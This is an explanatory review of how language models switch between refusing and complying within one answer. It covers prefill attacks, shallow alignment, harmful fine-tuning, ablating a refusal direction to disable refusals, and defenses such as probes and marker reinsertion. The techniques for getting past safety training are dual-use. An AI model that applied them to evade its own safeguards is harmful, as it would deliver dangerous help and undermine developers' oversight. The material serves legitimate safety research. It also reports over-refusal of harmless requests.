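# How language models switch between refusing and complying partway through an answer, and how to detect it

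## What it means for a model to change course within one answer

A mid-generation reversal is a switch between refusing and complying within one answer of a language model, or within one run of an AI agent. For example, a chatbot may decline to help with a crime and then explain how to commit it four sentences later, or it may start explaining and then break off with an apology. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often check that training by counting refusals. This works well when each answer either refuses or complies throughout, but an answer with a reversal does both.

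### Writing one token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes in the request and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the next step begins. In the notation of Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, with x for the request, y for the answer and θ for the network's weights, the probability of a whole answer is a product of these steps:

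$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything before it. A refusal is a run of tokens, each likely given the ones before it. No term in the product represents a decision to refuse, so the model in effect remakes the safety decision at every token. An answer of 300 tokens has 300 points at which the model could turn toward refusing or complying. The *depth* of such a point is the number of tokens before it.

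The risk of a turn varies widely from point to point. If each token carried a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of a turn, about a quarter of all 300-token answers would contain one. Most answers stay on course because each new token follows from the text already written. A passage that opens with a refusal usually goes on without helping, and Qi and colleagues think models learn that pattern from ordinary writing before any safety training. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, observe that models with standard safety training also tend to continue a harmful answer once they have begun one.

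The network's internal activity can foreshadow how an answer will end, so "remade" does not mean that each step starts from nothing. Researchers read this activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect one property. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a probe on the first token of a model's written reasoning predicted whether the model would finally refuse or comply, with a balanced accuracy of 0.763 to 0.878, where guessing scores 0.5. A control classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. The outcome therefore seems to take shape early in most cases. The probe's errors may be cases where the outcome was still undecided, or the probe may have been too simple to detect it.

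Unlike other language models, diffusion language models fill in many positions over several passes. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that even in these models, signs of refusal often appear while the model is writing an answer that ends up unsafe.

### How models learn to refuse

A model first learns from a vast amount of internet text, including plenty of harmful material. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model as knowledgeable and unsafe. Developers then use safety training to correct this, usually combining supervised training with training based on rewards.

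In the supervised part the model learns to imitate model answers. For a harmful request x and a safe answer r, training lowers this quantity, averaged over the data:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i})$$

Each term in the training loss trains the model to predict the next token of a refusal, given the part of the refusal already written. If all the safe answers begin with "Sorry", no term trains the model to apologize after half a page of harmful instructions. Human writers are unlikely to supply the missing examples because, as Qi and colleagues point out, it is unnatural for a person to write an answer that begins to help and then refuses.

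Yuan, Jiao and colleagues found that 99.5 percent of the refusals they examined from two of Meta's Llama 3 models contained the refusing words within the first five tokens. They see this as a problem because the model must judge the request before it has written any of the answer, when it has the least information, and because it doesn't learn to refuse later.

A typical refusal in training data has a stock apology followed by a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found both parts in 1,922 of the 2,163 answers in a public data set called Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. When they removed the apologies, kept the reasons and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the result, it answered 71 percent of one set of harmless questions that sound harmful, up from 39 percent. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another.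 So a model can withhold help without the stock apology. A model that refuses and then complies does the opposite, giving the apology but then helping anyway.

In the reward-based part of training, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's recent version. A supervised stage teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that stays within safety rules, and a refusal that points to alternatives. Reward models then score the final answer for helpfulness h and safety s, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. If an answer declines at first but then includes a severe violation, s is 0 and so is the reward.

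That penalty affects the model only if it produces such an answer during training. Qi and colleagues argue that this seldom happens, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening. They call the result *shallow alignment*, safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Scoring the whole answer is also an imprecise way to teach a model to stop partway through. A model that writes three harmful sentences and then stops still loses points on safety for them, though perhaps fewer than if it had finished.

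### Two directions and one worked example

Reversals happen in two directions. In *refuse-then-comply*, the model declines, then gives the harmful help or takes the harmful action. In *recovery*, which some researchers call course-correction, it starts to comply, then stops or refuses. The invented answer below, to a user who asked for a dangerous five-step procedure, contains one of each.

| Sentence | What the sentence does | Steps given so far | Decision |
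|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines the request | 0 of 5 | Refusing |
| 2 | Gives a reason: people could get hurt | 0 of 5 | Refusing |
| 3 | Mentions that the law restricts the subject | 0 of 5 | Refusing |
| 4 | States the first step | 1 of 5 | **Changes to complying** |
| 5 | States the second step | 2 of 5 | Complying |
| 6 | Breaks off and declines to go on | 2 of 5 | **Changes to refusing** |
| 7 | Repeats the reason | 2 of 5 | Refusing |
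| 8 | Offers to discuss safety rules instead | 2 of 5 | Refusing |

At roughly twenty tokens a sentence, the first change comes at a depth of about 60 tokens and the second at about 100. Through sentence 3, the user has received nothing useful. The recovery at sentence 6 withholds three of the five steps, but the user has already seen the other two. How much harm those two do depends on which steps they are, which counting sentences can't determine.

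Someone who read only the beginning and end of this answer would take it for an ordinary refusal. So would a program that looks for refusals in the opening words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses such a check to help models keep refusing under very random sampling, because a few tokens are usually enough to identify a refusal. The check suits ordinary refusals, but it stops by design after the opening words, so it can't detect what happens in sentence 4.

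### Three places where the change can fall

The change in the example happens entirely in the visible answer. Many current models write out reasoning first, also token by token, which adds more points where they can change course. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that a reasoning model could settle on refusal at the start of its reasoning, at any point during it, or in the transition from reasoning to answer. A model might plan the harmful text in its reasoning and then decline to write it, which is a recovery, or it might conclude that it must refuse and then comply.

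A model that deliberates at length has not necessarily reversed itself. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning, distinguishes two good outcomes that end in the same refusal. The model may go wrong and then correct itself, which is a recovery, or it may think the request through at length without ever going wrong, which is not.

An agent can change course between one action and the next. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or an email program, and its *trajectory* is the full record of its messages, reasoning and tool calls during the task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents that refuse on reading the task from agents that refuse after they have begun, which is called a *late refusal*. Late refusals worry them because the agent may already have gathered information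 or called outside services. A sent email can't be taken back, whereas a reader can ignore the first half of a bad answer. An agent can also refuse in words while its tool calls continue the task.

### Four things that look like reversals

Many good refusals include harmless help. In an example from Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI, GPT-5 declines to give figures for setting off pyrotechnics, then points to published safety standards and offers a checklist of questions for suppliers. A warning or refusal followed by harmless help is one consistent decision. The test is whether the later text provides what the user asked for. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, applies the same test. It requires substitute content to differ from the requested output, and it counts an answer that delivers a recognizable part of the task as partial compliance.

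A partial answer can be just as consistent. OpenAI's rules let a model describe car thieves' methods in broad, commonly known terms but forbid detailed guidance. An answer that stays within that limit gives less than the user wanted but never changes course. If the overview becomes working instructions in the sixth paragraph, the answer has become a reversal, even if no sentence marks the change. This is probably the hardest of the four for people or software to classify.

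Sometimes a model gives way because the user has written again. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user writes each new request in response to the agent's last reply, over 14.7 turns on average, and one measure covers failures that follow a refusal. New input came between the refusal and the failure, and may have caused the failure. A reversal in the strict sense needs no new user message. The distinction is less clear in agent runs, because each tool result is also new input. *BLINDSPOT* includes cases in which a permission lapses partway through the task. An agent that stops at that point has applied the same rule to changed facts, so it would be odd to call this a change of course.

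The last case that resembles a change of course comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of instructions for developers who use its Claude models, distinguishes refusals that the model writes from those in which a classifier halts the answer as it streams. The second kind can look like a recovery, although the model might have finished the answer if the classifier had not stopped it.

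### Graders, guard models and prefill

Researchers can't sort thousands of answers like this by hand, so they use a *grader*, which is a rule, a classifier or another language model that labels a finished answer or run as safe, harmful, refused or complied. They use these labels to compute an *attack success rate*, the share of a test's harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This rate depends on what the grader is given. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave theirs the request and the final answer without the reasoning, which suited their question but would hide a harmful plan that ended in a refusal. The rate also depends on which labels are available. A few schemes, such as the one in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), explicitly cover answers in which the model refuses and then complies anyway.

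A *guard model* is a separate model that developers train to classify prompts and answers as harmful or not, and use as a filter or grader. The training data for guard models may contain very few reversals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the answers to harmful prompts in two training sets and found 114 answers that both refused and were harmful in one set, or 0.26 percent, and none in the other.

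Recovery is hard to study for a different reason. A tester needs an answer that has already begun to comply, and a well-trained model rarely writes one. Testers usually get around this with a *prefill*, which is text they place at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue. Anthropic documents prefilling as an ordinary feature for steering answers, though some of its models don't support it and return an error.

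### What the evidence has to settle

The most basic question is what causes reversals. Three possible causes are the influence of the text so far, training data that covers only the openings of answers, and some change inside the network as the answer grows longer. Prefill tests provide some evidence, but they show what a model does after an opening it might never have written, so a spontaneous reversal could have another cause.

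It also matters why graders miss these answers, because every estimate of how often models reverse course, and of whether a remedy helps, depends on a grader's labels. If graders treat an opening apology as proof that an answer is safe, published rates of refuse-then-comply are too low by an unknown amount.

It is still unclear whether training for recovery makes a model's safety decisions more robust. A model that has practised stopping partway may have learned to respond to harm wherever it appears in the text, or it may have learned only to produce a stock apology later in the answer. A determined user could get past that apology as easily as a stock refusal at the start. The apology could also interrupt harmless answers, adding to *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

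## Tests that write the opening of the answer for the model

In a *prefill test*, researchers cut off an existing answer after its first k tokens, let the model continue from there, and have a grader label the result. They repeat this for a few hundred requests and several values of k, then plot the share of refusals or harmful answers against k.

An ordinary safety test samples a whole answer y from π_θ(y | x), where x is the request. A prefill test supplies the first k tokens of the answer and samples the rest from π_θ(y_{>k} | x, y_{≤k}). The request and the network are the same in both tests, so any change in the outcome comes from the supplied tokens. If the request alone determined whether the model refused, the refusal rate would be the same for every k.

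### Supplying a refusal

In 2024 Qi and colleagues ran the test in both directions on two models that are now old, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. With no prefill, 96.1 percent of answers from the chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7 percent of answers from the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable".

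To find out how much those few words contribute, the researchers supplied them to the *base models*, the versions from before safety training.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 base | Harmful answers, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the last of these openings, the Gemma base model gave fewer harmful answers than the 2.1 percent that the safety-trained Gemma gave with no prefill. This fits Qi and colleagues' view that models learn from ordinary writing to continue a refusal once it has started. Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of only making refusing words likely at the start, because the rest of the refusal follows.

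When the answer began with a bare apology, about one in seven answers from each base model still turned harmful. Beginning with an explicit "I cannot" prevented most of these turns. The safety-trained versions gave no harmful answers after any of the five refusal openings, although they had the rest of the answer in which to change course. This is good evidence that refuse-then-comply was rare in these two models when the request was plainly worded. Still, zero cases in 330 requests is compatible with a true rate of just under 1 percent, which would add up to many answers in a widely used chatbot.

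A forced refusal works less well on some other requests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which studies how to transfer safety from one model to another during writing, tested one as a baseline on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The grader accepted 99.0 percent of the answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, but only 74.5 percent on Sorry-Bench, another set. About a quarter of the Sorry-Bench answers failed even though they all began by declining. The forced opening also raised refusals of harmless requests from 10 to 29 percent on one set and from 11 to 23.7 percent on another, as expected when every request gets the same opening.

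### Supplying a harmful opening

For the opposite test, Qi and colleagues needed a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They obtained these from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked, and gave the first k tokens of each to the safety-trained models. The share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent. For the chat version of Llama 2 the figures were:

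| Harmful tokens supplied | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The first five harmful tokens cause most of the increase in harmful answers, and the next 35 add only 15 percentage points. Even with 40 harmful tokens already in place, 43 percent of the finished answers were not harmful, so the opening strongly influences this model's answer but does not fully determine whether it is harmful.

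A little arithmetic shows how a model can pass ordinary tests and fail this one. Let h be a harmful answer and h_1 its first token. Then

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor can stay as high as 1, meaning the model always completes the harmful answer once it has written the first token. An ordinary test measures the product, so the model looks safe. A prefill test supplies h_1, so it measures the second factor alone. Alignment is shallow when training has shrunk the first factor, or the first few, and left the later ones largely unchanged. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2 on examples of recovery, and its harmful share stayed below 5 percent at all four lengths.

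### Measuring where training changed the model

Qi and colleagues then looked for shallow alignment in the probabilities themselves. They gave a safety-trained model and its base version the same request and the same harmful answer. At each position they compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At position k it is

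$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The value is zero when the two models agree exactly. It grows large when the trained model strongly favours tokens to which the base model gives little probability.

The invented figures below sort all possible next tokens into three groups.

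| Next token | Position 1, trained | Position 1, base | Position 20, trained | Position 20, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gives or continues the help | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

At position 1, using natural logarithms, the sum is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.60) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.30), or about 2.16. At position 20 it is about 0.004, roughly 500 times smaller. The two models would therefore begin their answers quite differently, but twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the trained model continues almost exactly as the base model would.

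The measured curves for Llama 2 and Gemma had this general shape, with much higher values over the first few tokens than later. An early peak alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model has few sensible next words in the middle of a sentence, so two versions of a model would probably agree there on harmless text too. The prefill results make this explanation hard to accept, because a trained model that still had a strong tendency to break off harmful answers would not have completed more than half of them.

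Further training provides separate evidence. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on a small set of harmful examples. Within six training steps, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated such training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, strong over the first five tokens and weak afterwards. The harmful share ended at 4.6 percent, against 88.9 percent without the penalty. This result would be expected if the safety training had acted mainly on those first five tokens.

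### Openings of hundreds of tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from forty tokens, about two sentences, to thousands. Strong models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the researchers took them from a GPT model they had trained to misbehave. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. For each depth d, they gave the tested model the first d tokens of an answer, let it continue, and searched its next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

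On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent, including for recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was among the stronger models, but it refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens. Its refusal rate fell to between 0 and 15 percent on all four sets of harmful requests as the prefills grew towards 2,500 tokens.

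Models trained to recover kept refusing after longer prefills. Their training follows Qi and colleagues' method, using examples that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal within the first hundred or so tokens. After a 500-token prefill, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with this training still refused in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with 0 to 1.3 percent for the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, in which deeper training only moves the point of failure. That seems a little harsh, since the trained model still refused about half the time at five times the depth of its deepest examples. But fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut its refusals at a depth of 100 tokens from 90 to 10 percent.

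These curves record only refusals that come within fifty tokens, or two or three sentences, of where the model resumes. If a model resumes at token 100, writes harmful text for another 80 tokens and then stops, the test counts it as never having refused. The test also misses refusals in unusual words. Both errors make recovery look rarer than it is. The test can also make the opposite error, counting a model as having refused when it writes a stock phrase and then keeps helping. Qi and colleagues' grader judged the harmfulness of the answer rather than the presence of certain phrases, which may partly explain why their curve for Llama 2 levelled off instead of approaching total failure.

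### Bringing the refusal back

Chat models read a conversation as one text in which special markers show whose turn it is. During safety training, a refusal nearly always comes directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues inserted that marker again in the middle of a harmful answer.

The procedure pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy. Software adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appears, the user receives the refusal and the answer ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the model continues the original answer. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights.

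With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time on AdvBench after prefills of up to 500 tokens, and at least 90 percent on all four sets at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers could not insert the marker directly into Claude, so they added an extra assistant turn to approximate it. The table gives their results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last column shows how often each method wrongly refused or raised a false alarm on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

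| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Model trained to recover | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Model asked whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Marker inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe on the marker | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

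*Share of answers refused or stopped after a 500-token harmful prefill; for XSTest, share of harmless requests wrongly refused or flagged.*

The marker only returns the model to the one place in the text where it has learned to refuse, now with several hundred tokens of harmful writing in its context. That would also explain why the method depends on the model's earlier safety training. The marker adds no information about the request or the harm. In a separate experiment, attackers changed the request but not the opening of the answer. The marker reduced the average success of four such attacks on Llama 3.1 from 72 to 7.5 percent, but on Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, only from 98 to 60 percent.

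A refusal of this kind shows that the model could have refused at that point in the text. The model did not recover unaided, though, because outside software set the timing and inserted the cue.

### Reading harm at the marker

The probe in the table's last row classifies an answer as harmful or harmless without needing a written refusal. Software inserts the marker as before, and the probe uses the network's activity there. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. They cut each answer at 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which made 600,000 training examples. On separate validation data, the probes were more than 99.5 percent accurate across several families of models, whereas always guessing "harmless" would have been right about 67 percent of the time.

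Probes that read the last token the model had written did consistently worse than those that read the marker. At the marker, readings for harmful and harmless answers overlapped at first and separated as the answers grew longer. Although its training data went only 500 tokens deep, the probe caught nearly 100 percent of harmful answers at depths up to 2,500 tokens.

The probe raised few false alarms. With Gemma 2, the rate was zero on four standard tests of mathematics, science and programming, between 0.2 and 1.8 percent on three others covering general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.4 percent on XSTest. These rates count only the probe's alarms, and users would see more refusals because Gemma 2 by itself refused 14 percent of the XSTest requests.

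The probe is the main reason to think that a model still detects harm while it keeps writing. The clearest case is a small DeepSeek reasoning model that often failed to refuse even when the marker returned. The probe still caught nearly all of its harmful answers, so the information was present in the network but did not lead to a refusal. Similarly, Gemma 2 identified at least 95 percent of its harmful answers when asked about them, but it almost never stopped in ordinary writing.

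The judgment could instead arise only at the marker, where the network takes in all the earlier text, and play no part in the steps between. The probes' weaker results on ordinary tokens are consistent with this, as is a small analysis of Gemma 2, in which features connected with refusal were nearly inactive throughout a harmful passage and became active at the marker. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) favours the first account. Across four models, its probes found harm as clearly represented after a harmful prefill as in cases that ended in refusal.

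The training data is another reason for caution. The researchers say the harmful answers came from their misaligned GPT model and the harmless ones from two public collections. A probe could score well on such data partly by recognising the GPT model's style, and the long prefills in the main test came from the same model. The experiment with altered requests is a better check, because the tested model wrote the harmful text itself. Applied every 25 tokens, the probe cut the average success rate of attacks on Gemma 2 from 76.5 to 2 percent, a drop that style alone is unlikely to explain.

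### An opening the model did not write

A prefill test measures how often a model continues a harmful opening, but not how often it would write one itself. If a model began its answer harmfully once in every 1,000 plain requests, and then continued at the 42.1 percent rate that Qi and colleagues found after five prefilled tokens, it would complete about one harmful answer in every 2,400 requests.

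The second figure might also differ for openings that a model writes itself. A model that starts to comply unprompted may have treated the request as harmless, which would make it less likely to stop than a model whose opening was written for it. Tests with unusual sampling settings are closer to natural conditions because the model still writes every token, and the settings only change how randomly software picks among the likely ones. With such settings, Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 to 54.9 percent of the HEx-PHI requests. The model can evidently write non-refusing openings itself, at least under settings that a normal chatbot would not use.

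Some newer models can also recognise that they didn't write a prefill. In results hosted by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9 to 35 percent of prefills that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the prefill, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

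Those experiments tested preferences rather than responses to harmful requests, but the same thing could happen in a safety test. If a model stops because the opening doesn't fit its own views or style, the test counts a recovery, even though the model might not recover from a harmful opening it wrote itself. This could affect the results for every model in *Any-Depth Alignment*, since none of them wrote the long prefills. But the bias would make models look better at recovering than they are, so it can't explain why refusal collapsed.

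### Newer results, and the end of prefilling on Claude

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) still found this weakness in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. It prefilled five models' answers with 5 to 25 harmful tokens and measured an average attack success rate of 49.6 percent. The paper's training method, which was not designed for prefills, lowered that rate to 21.7 percent. Results varied widely by model. Two sizes of Gemma 2 and one Qwen 2.5 model stayed at or below 5.5 percent at every prefill length, but according to the paper, others may need training aimed at prefills.

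Standard safety training fared badly again in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026). It made small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models look almost perfectly safe on ordinary tests, but with a prefill the average attack success rate rose by 59 percentage points to 65 percent for Gemma 2, and by 40 points to 43 percent for Llama 3.1. The paper's alternative, which trains the model to take on a safe role and not just to refuse, had much smaller increases on most models. Many of the models in these two papers date from 2024, so the results are better evidence that the problem persists under common training methods than of how the newest models behave. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine provide the broadest evidence in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), which they describe as the largest study of its kind to date. They point out that open-weight models support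 prefilling by design and have to rely mainly on their internal safeguards.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse to accept a prefill. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilling (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Prefilling still returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as it did on Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

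This protects users without making the model any better at stopping, and it prevents outside researchers from repeating the Claude Sonnet 4 experiment on newer Claude models. Anthropic can still run such tests internally. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 explains that the company left partial prefills available to its automated auditor, an AI model that probes other models for bad behaviour. Anthropic told the model that scores these audits not to count what follows a partial prefill towards many of its criteria, because outsiders could no longer exploit it. That is reasonable for estimating misuse, but it gives less weight to the behaviour that a study of recovery needs to measure.

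The auditor now relies more on *full-turn prefills*, in which it inserts complete harmful replies earlier in the conversation and then lets the model answer a new message. Anthropic calls partial prefills more powerful. Full-turn prefills also test something different, because the model starts its next answer at a new turn marker, where safety training has the most effect.

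## What happens inside the network when a refusal holds, fails or returns

Prefill tests show that a few words at the start of an answer can determine whether a model refuses, but not what changes in the network to cause this. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record its internal activity, alter that activity while the model writes, and see whether the answer changes.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so a property such as harmfulness can correspond to a direction in that space.

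### Finding and testing a refusal direction

A *refusal direction* causes refusal when researchers add it to a model's activations and weakens refusal when they remove it. The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave a chat model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the marker tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer l and marker position i, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

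$$r_i^{(l)} = \bar{x}_{i,\,\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \bar{x}_{i,\,\text{harmless}}^{(l)}$$

This gave one candidate for every combination of layer and position. The researchers tried the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best turned refusal on and off while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

With r for the chosen vector and r̂ for the same vector scaled to length one, the two tests change an activation x as follows:

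$$\text{adding: } x' = x + r \qquad\qquad \text{removing: } x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0). Adding it to a harmless instruction at (1, 7) gives (5, 7), whose first number matches the harmful average. Removing the direction from a harmful instruction at (5, 3) gives (0, 3). The second number doesn't change in either case because the two averages have the same second number.

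Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions; one Gemma model, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Some refusals survived the removal of the refusal direction. On another set of harmful requests, the modified 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 79.9 percent without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) and 22.6 percent with its usual one. The model's refusals apparently also depended on something other than that direction.

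Later work also casts doubt on how much of refusal a single direction can explain. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each group of requests they tested. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compared one direction with a probe that could use the whole activation, on 70 harmful requests that a small Qwen model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Given a randomly chosen refusal and a randomly chosen compliance, the best single direction had a 73% chance of giving the refusal the higher reading, and the probe had about an 85% chance. Guessing would have a 50% chance.

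The refusal direction can still determine whether the model refuses in particular cases. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 selected cases in which the model had stopped refusing. Moving the activations along this direction restored refusal in 11 of them, while an equally large move in a random direction restored it in one.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two kinds of request could represent harm, refusal, or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token before the answer, and checked whether each of these exceptions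 looked more like a refused harmful request or an answered harmless one.

| Request | Resembles, at the end of the instruction | Resembles, just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Harmful requests it refuses | Harmless requests it answers |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless requests it answers | Harmful requests it refuses |

The activations differ by whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. That would help explain why Zhang and colleagues could restore refusals by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn, since refusal forms at those tokens.

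Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these two positions. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

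A reader of the researchers' online post objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a model that truly refused would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in reply that the direction may work in a shallower way, by bringing out words that carry the meaning of refusal. If it produces only the words, it may not stop the model from helping in the next sentence, which would be refuse-then-comply. The experiment used one-word replies, so it can't settle this.

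The low cosine is weaker evidence than the question test. An early version of *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reported a similar cosine and concluded that refusal depends on something separate from harm. Its author, Alex Kwon, withdrew that conclusion after finding that harmless requests with alarming words had distorted the comparison. In a better-controlled test, the model refused every harmful request, whether or not it contained such words. It also refused 59 percent of harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8 percent of ordinary ones, although the two groups came from different collections. Refusal in that model therefore follows harm quite closely, but not always.

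Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied which information refusal depends on. Much of the work used OLMo-3, an open model whose developer also released versions from earlier in training. The directions that represent moral content in OLMo-3 formed during its initial training on general text. Their cosine similarity to the final version was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and rose to 0.999. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor in the model before safety training. Safety training apparently built most of the refusal mechanism on top of existing understanding.

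To test cause and effect in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied parts of the moral content from one request in each pair to the other. Copying more of it shifted the model's moral judgments further, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. Refusal in OLMo-3 thus seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to leave most of the model's moral knowledge unused. This may not hold for other models, because Llama 3.1 drew on broad moral content in a similar test and the result for Qwen2.5 was unclear.

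### Where the refusal signal forms and fades

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the refusal signal through the request token by token. They wrote 40 pairs of requests that differed only in the harmful element, such as a question about making a weapon and the same question about making a cake. They recorded Qwen2.5-3B's activations on the harmful request, copied them into the model's run on the harmless one at one token position and a few neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model now refused.

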